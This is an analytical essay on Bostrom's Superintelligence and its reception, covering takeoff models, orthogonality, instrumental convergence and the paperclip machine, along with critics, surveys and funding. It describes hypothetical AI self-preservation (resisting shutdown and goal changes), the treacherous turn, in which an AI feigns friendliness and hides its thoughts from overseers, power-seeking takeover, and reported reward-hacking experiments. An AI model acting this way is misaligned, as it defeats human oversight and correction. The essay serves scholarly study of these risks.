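I is the system's intelligence, O is optimisation power (the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system), and R is recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement). Intelligence grows quickly if the effort is large or improvements are easy to find.

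The effort to make an AI system more intelligent comes from the system itself, the project building it and the rest of the world. At first, people do nearly all the work. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system contributes more than everyone else combined. After that, any gain in intelligence also increases the effort going into the next gain.

In a simple case, the system does all the work of improving itself, and its optimisation power equals its intelligence, I, which starts at 1. The result then depends entirely on how recalcitrance changes as the system improves.

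| Recalcitrance R | Growth rate dI/dt | Intelligence at time t | Time until I = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/I | I² | 1/(1 − t) | 0.99 |
| 1 | I | eᵗ | 4.6 |
| √I | √I | (1 + t/2)² | 18 |
| I | 1 | 1 + t | 99 |

If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If it rises in step with intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort and growth is linear. If it falls as 1/I, each gain adds effort and also makes the next gain easier. Intelligence then reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and becomes infinite at t = 1. The three cases differ only in recalcitrance, so anyone who assumes a particular curve for it has already decided whether there will be an explosion, much as Chalmers did by assuming the proportionality thesis.

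Bostrom works through an example close to the first row. He supposes that before the crossover, people supply a constant effort c and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if recalcitrance is falling as 1/I. He then lets it keep falling and adds the system's own effort:

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

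From the crossover, where I = c, the next doubling of the system's capability takes 7.5 months. Its capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

This example depends on measuring intelligence on roughly the same scale as computing power. If intelligence instead rises with the logarithm of computing power, the same history shows steady effort producing steady growth, which means recalcitrance has been constant. Adding the machine's own effort would then produce growth that is exponential but never becomes infinite. Bostrom says that his examples are only illustrations and that physical limits would stop the growth. MIRI stresses this in his defence. The defence is fair, but it means the examples are not evidence that recalcitrance will be low.

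Bostrom's evidence is that useful resources may already exist for the first machine that can exploit them, a situation he calls an "overhang". Its makers could buy far more computers once it looked promising. The machine could also learn by reading. Bostrom describes TextRunner, a program that extracted simple facts from 500 million web pages, and imagines a successor that reads as fast but understands as much as a ten-year-old, and so could absorb the Library of Congress within weeks.

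*Superintelligence 6* judges the chapter's case for a faster takeoff weak, partly because AI projects have probably used up these overhangs already and could benefit from each only once. Later developments support this criticism on reading. As Burden and colleagues explain, developers train language models on a huge body of text before giving them particular tasks. The models are therefore trained on this text before they reach human-level ability, so reading it can't cause a sudden leap afterwards. AI systems have also overtaken people at one kind of task after another over several years, whereas Bostrom's graph has a single human baseline.

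Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, examined the opposite possibility, that recalcitrance rises with intelligence because a system finds the easy improvements first. If both quantities are linear in I, then

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (gI + h)

and as I increases, the growth rate settles at a/g. Growth becomes linear and there is no explosion. Benthall is right about this but wrong to say that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom wrote that a fast or moderate takeoff would be possible even if recalcitrance rose slightly, because effort would grow as well. The third row of the table shows a case of this kind. It takes about four times as long as the exponential case to reach 100, which is still quick if the unit of time is a week and slow if it is a decade. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, makes a similar point about exponential growth on its blog: a savings account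 that pays 1% interest grows exponentially, but nobody would call it a wealth explosion.

Benthall also tried to find the recalcitrance of one important ability, prediction. An agent can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or obtaining better data. Accuracy can't go beyond perfection, hardware limits speed, and the agent has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions without data. These limits do not show that a machine would stop near the human level, and it might acquire better hardware. The point about data is more persuasive, because a machine has to get data from the world, and nobody can tell from its program how long that will take.

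Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, but admits that nobody knows the shape of the recalcitrance curve. His arguments show that a fast takeoff is possible and worth preparing for, but give little reason to think it is likely.

### A decisive strategic advantage

The speed of the takeoff affects how many projects will have a superintelligence at the same time. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to allow complete domination of the world. To see how long leads usually last, he looked at six technologies over which the superpowers competed, including the atomic bomb, satellites and intercontinental missiles, and found that the nearest rival caught up within 1 to 60 months. A takeoff lasting days would probably be over before a second project began its own, whereas one lasting decades would probably involve several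 projects at once.

A moderate takeoff might or might not leave one project far ahead. Suppose a project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader is six months ahead. When the leader finishes, its rival is still three months from the crossover. The modest lead has become enormous because growth accelerates near the end. The arithmetic is correct, but the example assumes this acceleration, so doubts about recalcitrance apply here too.

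A project with a decisive advantage could form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He notes that the United States may have had such an advantage for some years after it built the atomic bomb in 1945. Bertrand Russell, later a campaigner against nuclear weapons, was among those who proposed attacking other countries, or threatening to, before they could build their own. The United States did not take over the world, so an agent with such power need not use it. This is only slightly reassuring about machines, because the restraint came from the goals and fears of the people in charge.

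### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would not necessarily be wise and kind, although many people expect it to be. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. There are a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

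Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still plan his week perfectly. Bostrom's argument relies only on the man's ability to plan, because a machine that plans brilliantly is dangerous even if its aims make no sense.

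The oldest objection comes from moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, AI has a decent chance of discovering and adopting them. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would do what is right whether or not its designers wanted it to.

Bostrom had already replied that a machine could be excellent at planning yet lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral truths. Even if it grasped them and was somewhat motivated to act on them, a stronger desire could override that motivation. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, likewise argues that the objection misunderstands moral internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate the people who make them. *Against Coercion* even gives a reason for doubt when it notes that moral agents,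 unlike falling stones, can break the laws that apply to them. Realism therefore makes it possible, but not certain, that a superintelligence would be good.

Another objection is that intelligence can't be separated from values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic for this reason. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a good account of animals, and perhaps nothing can learn without valuing something, but it doesn't follow that a learner must value what people value. A mosquito's needs, for example, shape what it learns but conflict with ours.

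In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, a summary for a philosophy blog, Dung gives a more appealing version of the same thought. Clever people learn and reason better in general, so they should also reason better about morality. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. But scientists are humans who grew up among humans, so their example is little evidence about a mind with a different origin. Dung adds that the present state of AI research gives further reason to think that a superintelligence could have bad goals.

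Data from AI models in *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to test and improve the behaviour of robots, appear to challenge the orthogonality thesis. The paper concludes that a system approaching general intelligence naturally acquires common sense, which makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. But the models had learned from human writing, so their common sense may come from that training and not from intelligence itself. MIRI had made a related point, that a person can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them. It was replying to Davis, who thought that a machine able to manipulate people would need to understand their morality and could then easily follow it.

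The thesis withstands these objections largely because it is so modest. Bostrom states in a footnote that it is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not which are easy to build. But the danger depends on which goals real machines are likely to have. On that question, he mainly observes that it is easier to build a machine that wants only to calculate the digits of pi than one with human values. That was reasonable for goals that programmers write by hand. It is less clearly true of a system that learns from vast amounts of human writing, so evidence from language models is relevant to which goals are likely, even though it does not refute the thesis.

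### Instrumental convergence and the paperclip machine

If a superintelligence might want almost anything, its behaviour could seem impossible to predict. Bostrom argues that some predictions are still possible, because agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful. He calls this instrumental convergence and lists five such means:

- staying in existence, since an agent can do more for its goals if it is still there
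- keeping its present goals, since a future self with other goals would not pursue them
- becoming more intelligent
- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

Bostrom credits the idea to Omohundro, who had called these tendencies "basic drives", but he avoids that phrase because it suggests an urge. He points out that people do not have a drive to file their tax returns, but most file them anyway to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

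Bostrom allows for exceptions to each item. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. It might not bother to learn something if it can rely on an expert. He mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Resources are less attractive if they are hard to obtain or if equally powerful rivals already hold them.

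The paperclip machine, which Bostrom had first described in 2003, shows how these means could become dangerous. Someone gives a superintelligence the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It is not hostile to people, but they might switch it off, and their bodies and planet contain material for more paperclips. It therefore stops them from interfering and turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclips and paperclip factories.

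Giving a machine a limited goal may not limit the resources it seeks. In a footnote to the 2012 paper, Bostrom considers a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. Even a tiny increase in certainty would serve its goal, so it keeps checking and acquiring resources for more checks. The example works only if using extra resources doesn't count against the machine's goal. A goal that penalized effort, or that was satisfied by 99% confidence, would avoid this particular failure, but its designers would have to get those details right too.

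Bostrom combines these claims in the chapter "Is the default outcome doom?". He argues that the first superintelligence may gain a decisive advantage, need not share human values, and would probably seek unlimited resources whatever its goal. Humans are made of atoms it could use and depend on many other resources it could take, so humanity could quickly become extinct. By "default" he means what would happen without a special effort to prevent it, and much of the rest of the book is about what that effort would involve.

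### Giving a machine the right goals

Bostrom argues that a goal that sounds better than making paperclips could also go wrong, because a machine might achieve it in a way that its makers never wanted. He calls this perverse instantiation. In his examples, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If it is told not to touch the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. A machine told to make people happy puts electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres, or copies people onto computers and replays one minute of ecstasy for ever. A machine that seeks reward might take control of the reward signal and set it to the maximum.

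These are more systematic versions of Yudkowsky's warning about tiny smiling faces. Bostrom agrees with him that a superintelligence could know what people meant without caring. He adds that it would have a reason to pretend to care until it was strong enough to resist correction.

Researchers have since observed milder failures of this sort in trained systems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one, but it was rewarded for how high the red brick's top was when it let go, so it stood the red brick on end. These experiments confirm that a poorly chosen reward can lead a machine to do the wrong thing very efficiently, but both systems were simple and neither could hide its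 mistake.

Bostrom doubts that testing would reveal whether a superintelligence is friendly. An unfriendly machine that wanted its makers to let it out would behave as well in a closed test environment as a friendly one. He calls the moment when it becomes strong enough to stop pretending the "treacherous turn". He also tells a plausible story about how people might fail to expect it. For years, smarter cars and robots cause fewer accidents, and critics who predicted disaster are repeatedly wrong. Everyone concludes that more intelligence means more safety, which is true of weak machines but not of those that can plan around their overseers.

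Bostrom's idea of a treacherous turn shows a real weakness in testing, but it also makes his view hard to test. If safe and dangerous machines would both behave well, then no amount of good behaviour is strong evidence against the danger. Examining a machine's internal workings might distinguish the two, though Bostrom suspects that a clever enough machine would expect this and disguise its thoughts.

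Bostrom divides safeguards into two groups. Capability control limits what a machine can do, for example by confining it, keeping its abilities low or installing tripwires that shut it down if they detect something suspicious. Motivation selection tries to shape its goals. Its makers could write goals or rules directly, give it modest ambitions, start from a mind that already has good motives and enhance it, or tell the machine how to work out the right values. Yudkowsky's idea of serving what people would want if they knew more and thought faster is an example of the last approach.

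Even after people agree on the right values, someone still has to get them into the machine. Bostrom calls this the value-loading problem. Programmers can easily define a paperclip count but not happiness or justice, so he compares several indirect methods, including rewards, artificial evolution and letting the machine gradually learn what people value. He thinks the problem is especially serious because there may be only one chance to solve it. A superintelligence with bad goals would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its goals.

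### From useful means to catastrophe

Philosophers have recently paid more attention to instrumental convergence than to orthogonality. Thorstad argues that writers on the subject fail to distinguish three claims: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that many agents will therefore pursue power, and that many will pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, they will permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, but Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence mainly supports the first.

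Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A machine with several goals might be similarly restrained. To argue that catastrophe will follow, one has to show that the machine's makers will give it goals so badly wrong that it would accept disempowering humans to achieve them. A machine that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea also has the wrong goals, but it would not be dangerous.

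Thorstad thinks such extreme errors are becoming less likely, because language models understand what people mean. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The test is a fair answer to examples in which a machine follows a crude instruction literally. It shows much less about what a more powerful system would do when it had something to gain, and a machine planning a treacherous turn would give the same reply.

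Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. Thorstad examines one such attempt, a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified example, being shut down leads to one outcome, while staying on lets an agent choose between two others. If we know nothing about which outcome the agent prefers, its favourite is twice as likely to be one that requires staying on. If staying on offered 99 outcomes, the odds would be 99 to 1. In this sense, most possible agents would avoid being shut down.

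Thorstad replies with a thought experiment in which designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent can never return. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most agents will choose to go there. Either this is an easy solution to the problem, or a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same. In the second case, we can learn little about what real agents will do by counting states. This is an effective objection to arguments that assume every possible set of preferences is equally likely, since nobody builds a machine by choosing its preferences at random.

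In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of Bostrom's claim. Tarsney treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes, and proves that, on several versions of this definition, an agent with unknown goals will tend to choose more power over less. But many pairs of options can't be ranked this way. For example, if there are four possible outcomes, the definition doesn't rank options A and B when A lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely, and B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to a half and leaves the others at a sixth each.

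| Agent | Chance of a good outcome with A | Chance of a good outcome with B |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes only one outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses A, and one that is hard to please chooses B. Without knowing something about the agent's goals, we can't say which option gives it more useful power, so instrumental convergence does not predict its choice.

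Tarsney finds, however, that a good chance of nearly absolute power would tempt most agents, because with that power they could bring about almost any outcome they liked. The exceptions are agents that are already doing well or would have to sacrifice a lot to try. The temptation would be much weaker in a world with many strong competitors. The danger therefore depends on whether one machine can gain a decisive strategic advantage, and so on recalcitrance. Tarsney does not argue that machines will have random goals or that it is hard to give them good ones.

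Other critics attack parts of the thesis. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, uses decision theory to test whether it holds for agents with randomly selected desires. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some means are convergent but not that power is one of them. Disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to deal with. Sharadin (2024) argues that the thesis depends on the idea that resources or survival "promote" an agent's goals, and that neither of two accounts of promotion supports the frightening conclusions.

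*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes the claim that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, and so has not failed to take the necessary means to any goal it has. A commenter on a LessWrong post about the paper replied that this seems to be a dispute about words. In the commenter's view, the machines to fear are those that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, and they would resist a change of goals whether or not logic required it. The reply succeeds for machines that care about the future in this way. But the paper still shows that rationality alone may not make a machine protect its goals, so designers might be able to build one that lets people change them.

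### The book as academic work

Oxford University Press published the book, and the title page lists Bostrom's posts at FHI, the Faculty of Philosophy and the Oxford Martin School. It has about 260 pages of text, 44 pages of notes and 20 of bibliography. Bostrom also distances himself from the subject's past. He hardly uses the word "singularity" because he thinks it has gathered too many meanings and an air of techno-utopianism, and he puts little weight on graphs of accelerating growth.

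Academics could also recognise the book's method. Bostrom breaks large questions into types and compares them, with tables of control methods, value-loading techniques and kinds of system, from "oracles" that only answer questions to "sovereigns" that act freely in the world. A specialist could dispute one entry without judging the whole book. The classifications gave later researchers a set of named problems to choose from, although they do not show that any of the methods would work or that the lists are complete.

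In the preface, Bostrom is unusually frank about his uncertainty. He writes that many of his points are "probably wrong" and that he may have missed considerations that would overturn his conclusions. He says he chose each "might" and "probably" with care, but he thinks the alternative views are worse, especially the view that people can safely ignore superintelligence for now. This candour suits a speculative subject. It also protects the book from criticism, because showing that a scenario is unlikely often doesn't contradict anything Bostrom asserted.

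Bostrom had no experimental evidence for his argument. Benthall complains that the book's growth equation has no units for intelligence, optimisation power or recalcitrance, so nobody could compare it with data. The book's formal models describe ideal agents, such as one that reasons perfectly from its evidence, rather than the neural networks that had begun to transform AI in 2012. According to Burden and colleagues, nearly all work on the subject before 2014 was theoretical, and experiments became common only later.

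Bostrom seems to have been aware of the difficulty. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl to help them build nests. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, thinks they should first learn how to tame owls, but most of the flock flies off to look for an owl egg. The two or three who stay behind to work on taming find it very hard, especially without an owl to practise on. Bostrom leaves the fable unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

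## Reviews, endorsements and money, 2014–2016

*Superintelligence* sold far better than academic books usually do. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), the New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, calls it a *Times* best-seller. In *Science AMA Series*, a public question-and-answer session, Bostrom (2014) specified that it was on the newspaper's list of science books. In August 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates also recommended it. According to Ough, Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the BBC a warning about AI similar to Musk's, and Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* prints both.

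These endorsements brought the subject attention and money, but they are poor evidence of academic standing. Musk, Gates and Hawking were not AI researchers, as a contributor noted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). An Oxford academic who had worked with Bostrom told the Financial Times that runaway superintelligence "would not even be in the top 10" of existential threats. The academic asked not to be named, so the published reviews may understate the doubts of people close to FHI.

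### The critics

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, called the book's first three chapters the best survey he had seen of the routes to superhuman intelligence, but found serious flaws in the rest. Davis published this detailed review in *Artificial Intelligence*, one of the field's main journals.

Davis objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity and expects a large gain in it to bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis answered that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect, so a superintelligence might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but little more control over the world. MIRI replied that Bostrom's routes to superintelligence have little in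 common with the differences between animal brains. The reply is fair, but it also means that nature offers little evidence for Bostrom's view.

Davis also thought that ethics would be one of the easier problems in AI. He suggested choosing a group of admirable people, all dead so that the machine could not manipulate them, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The machine could learn their views from biographies. MIRI objected that if programmers write the rule before the machine is intelligent, they have to define "disapprove" in code, but if they wait until it can understand the word, they already need a reason to trust it. Language models have since supported half of Davis's view, because they learn a great deal about human morality from text. Whether a much more capable machine would act on that knowledge is still disputed.

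Davis took the risk seriously enough to propose that every intelligent robot contain a device, out of its reach, that would cut the power or set off a small grenade. This might work for a robot but not for a program that had copied itself to other computers. He also had no objection to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, a more drastic remedy than Bostrom's.

John Searle reviewed the book in the New York Review of Books in October 2014. He argued that computers are not conscious and therefore "have, literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". In his view, the chess computer Deep Blue did not play chess against Garry Kasparov, since it had no idea that it was playing. He saw no real danger of machines deciding to destroy us, because he thought they had no real motives.

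Bill Hibbard, whose plan for a benevolent AI Yudkowsky had criticised in 2008, disagreed with Searle. His *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) says that the danger lies in what a machine does, whether or not it is conscious. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) gives the example of Knight Capital, whose faulty trading software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 without any malice. Bostrom had also written in a footnote that his argument did not depend on whether machines have real intentions, and Chalmers had defined intelligence by behaviour for the same reason. Searle's argument therefore does not affect the book's main claims. Any reassurance it offers might also be temporary, because, as The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out, Searle allowed that people may one day build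 machines that duplicate the brain, including its consciousness.

The historian Edward Moore Geist, a nuclear security fellow at Stanford, agreed with Bostrom that consciousness was irrelevant but disagreed about nearly everything else. His article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* (Geist, 2015), drew its evidence from the history of AI. In the late 1950s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell built the General Problem Solver, a program that could solve any fully specified puzzle given enough computing power. It did poorly on practical problems because few are fully specified. By the 1970s, researchers had concluded that a program's power depends mostly on its knowledge and very little on its method of reasoning. Geist inferred that a machine could not become superintelligent by refining its reasoning alone.

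Adding knowledge has costs too. Geist cites analyses from the 1980s in which the time needed to answer a simple question could, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the amount a program knows. Suppose that each extra fact doubles the work. Since

2¹⁰ = 1,024

a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more facts. This is a real reason to expect diminishing returns, but it concerns the worst case. People get round such problems with rules of thumb, and Geist gave no reason to think that human rules of thumb are near the best possible. He accepted that human-level AI could be built, and nothing in his argument puts the limit just above that level.

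Geist's other main example was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could change its own concepts and rules. In 1981 Lenat entered it in a national tournament of a science-fiction wargame, in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet. The other players laughed at its strange fleet, but it beat all of theirs. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 it won again with a completely different strategy. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit, because most of the program's ideas were useless and he had to weed them out. He also had to restrict its ability to modify itself, because some of the changes damaged it.

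Geist concluded that a machine clever enough to keep inventing concepts would probably alter its own goals by accident. If so, Bostrom was wrong to expect a superintelligence to protect its goals, and giving it good ones would not keep people safe. Geist called Bostrom's book "a solution that will not work to a problem that probably does not exist". Those two claims are hard to reconcile, because Geist thought the goals would drift towards survival and reproduction, and a powerful machine with those goals would be at least as dangerous as the one Bostrom described.

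Geist also ridiculed a scenario in which a superintelligence works out how proteins fold and then persuades someone to mix mail-order proteins into a tiny machine. He argued that real inventions come only after a long series of failures, however brilliant the inventor. AI systems have since made what Burden and colleagues call a promising breakthrough on protein folding. Those systems learned from structures that biologists had spent decades determining by experiment, so the example partly supports Geist's point about knowledge.

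Geist, an opponent with no reason to exaggerate Bostrom's influence, wrote that academics had largely dismissed Yudkowsky's ideas until Bostrom brought them into "mainstream intellectual discourse".

### Two favourable reviews

Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, reviewed the book for *Futures*, where Bostrom had debated his five critics in 2003. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) thought Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis" that people can ignore the future risks of AI. He was less convinced about a fast takeoff. He cited Robin Hanson's argument that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it, and a warning from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, that AI research might hit "a kind of wall" as problems became more complex. He also found the policy advice thin, because Bostrom wanted superintelligence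 developed only for the benefit of all humanity but said little about how to get competing companies to cooperate. Brundage thanked Seth Baum and Katja Grace for their comments and later worked at FHI, so his approval came from inside a fairly small circle.

Paul Thorn's review for *Minds and Machines*, *Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence*, is better evidence that the book had reached other philosophers. Thorn, who taught in Düsseldorf, judged that Bostrom had successfully defended his main thesis, that there are credible reasons to regard AI as a significant risk to humanity's future. He and a colleague were about to use the book as the main text for a philosophy course, covering a chapter a week.

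Thorn's one objection was that Bostrom had underestimated part of the problem. Bostrom thought a machine's standards of evidence would be easier to get right than its goals, because machines that start with different beliefs will converge if they see enough of the same evidence. Suppose that one machine gives a hypothesis odds of 1 to 1 and another gives it odds of 1 to 100. Each then makes 20 observations that are twice as likely if the hypothesis is true. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, their odds become roughly

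1,000,000 : 1 and 10,000 : 1

and both are nearly certain. Thorn pointed out that the machine must first decide what counts as an observation. If it accepts false reports as evident, more data will only make it more confident in its mistake. The objection is a good one, and it makes Bostrom's case for concern stronger.

### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation that works to reduce existential risks, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico. FHI took part. The institute then issued an open letter, which more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by January 11. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists the president of AAAI, the three founders of DeepMind, Stuart Russell and his co-author Peter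 Norvig among the signatories. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also signed, as did Eric Horvitz and Margaret Boden, who had served on AAAI's sceptical panel six years earlier.

The letter's wording helps explain why such different people could agree. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) says that AI has huge potential benefits and that researchers should learn how to "reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls". It calls for work on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", in fields ranging from economics and law to computer security. It does not mention superintelligence, an intelligence explosion or human extinction. A longer document with the same title, which Daniel Dewey of FHI helped write, does discuss superintelligence and the difficulty of controlling it. That discussion is in a section on long-term research,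 after sections on jobs, law, autonomous weapons and software errors.

Horvitz and Boden could therefore sign without changing their minds. The 2009 panel had also wanted more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems. The signatures show that leading AI researchers now considered safety a proper subject for their field and were willing to say so alongside Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but they do not show that those researchers expected a superintelligence.

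Russell went further than the letter. In 2014 he had published an article on superintelligent machines with Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In a later exchange, which MIRI quotes, he described the danger without assuming consciousness or rapid self-improvement. When a machine optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the result may be terrible.

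Two variables are enough to show this. A factory has 100 hours a week to divide between production, x, and maintenance, y. Its owners want both, and the value to them is x × y, which is greatest at 50 hours each:

50 × 50 = 2,500

The owners tell a machine to maximise production, because production is easy to measure. It sets x to 100 and y to 0, and the result is worth nothing to them. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. AI researchers found Russell's version of the argument easier to accept than Bostrom's, because every engineer who has chosen a poor objective has seen the same problem on a small scale. However, a poor objective could lead to human extinction only if the machine were so capable that people could not correct the mistake.

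### Etzioni's survey and the reply

Other prominent researchers disagreed in public. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that "if we are spectacularly lucky" AI would have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. In support, he cited a study of 95 past predictions about human-level AI, which had found experts no better than amateurs. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, replied that if nobody can predict when human-level AI will arrive, nobody can be confident that it is far away. Sotala was right, and AI's progress by 2026 has made Brooks's forecast look far too cautious.

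Meanwhile, the blog Marginal Revolution published a list of eminent AI researchers who rejected fears about AI. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* responded with a list of eminent researchers who shared those fears, but neither list could show how common either opinion was.

In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on behalf of Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives to researchers with long records of important work. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

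| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He combined the last two groups and reported in *MIT Technology Review* that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, and Etzioni counted him among the unworried. Bostrom would have fitted the same category, since he thought the experts in his own survey expected human-level AI too soon. They added that by this logic people should ignore the dangers of climate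 change that lie decades ahead.

Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni had drawn the wrong conclusion. His figures also agree with Müller and Bostrom's survey, since anyone who shared the typical forecast of the most cited authors in that survey would have chosen "more than 25 years" in 2016. Dafoe and Russell joked that Etzioni's headline could have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That would also have been an overstatement, because people can give a likely date for something without being sure it will happen.

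The survey is still useful because it reached people whom FHI had not invited to anything. A quarter of those who replied thought superintelligence would never come. Some senior researchers put the same opinion in print. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* disputes a major report in which researchers from AI100, a long-term study of AI based at Stanford, dismissed superhuman robots as something from the movies.

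In November 2016 Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He and his critics agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but they did not resolve the rest of their disagreement.

### Grants and new centres

On January 15, 2015, days after the letter appeared, Musk announced a $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute for research grants, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported. Ough calls the gift the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. Researchers at FHI received $1.8 million from the first round of grants. According to Brundage, $1.5 million of this was for a centre led by Bostrom.

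These grants are hard to classify. Applicants competed for them and reviewers judged the proposals, but the competition existed only because a rich admirer of Bostrom's book had paid for it, and an organisation already worried about existential risk ran it. Winning a grant showed that a project was among the best in the new field, but not that scholars outside it thought the field worth funding.

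A €2 million grant from the European Research Council was a stronger endorsement. The council funds research in every discipline, and panels of established scholars choose a small share of the proposals it receives. It had no prior commitment to Bostrom's subject. But the grant was for research on ethical decisions about catastrophic threats in general. As with its study of enhancement ten years before, FHI had won public money for a topic broader than superintelligence.

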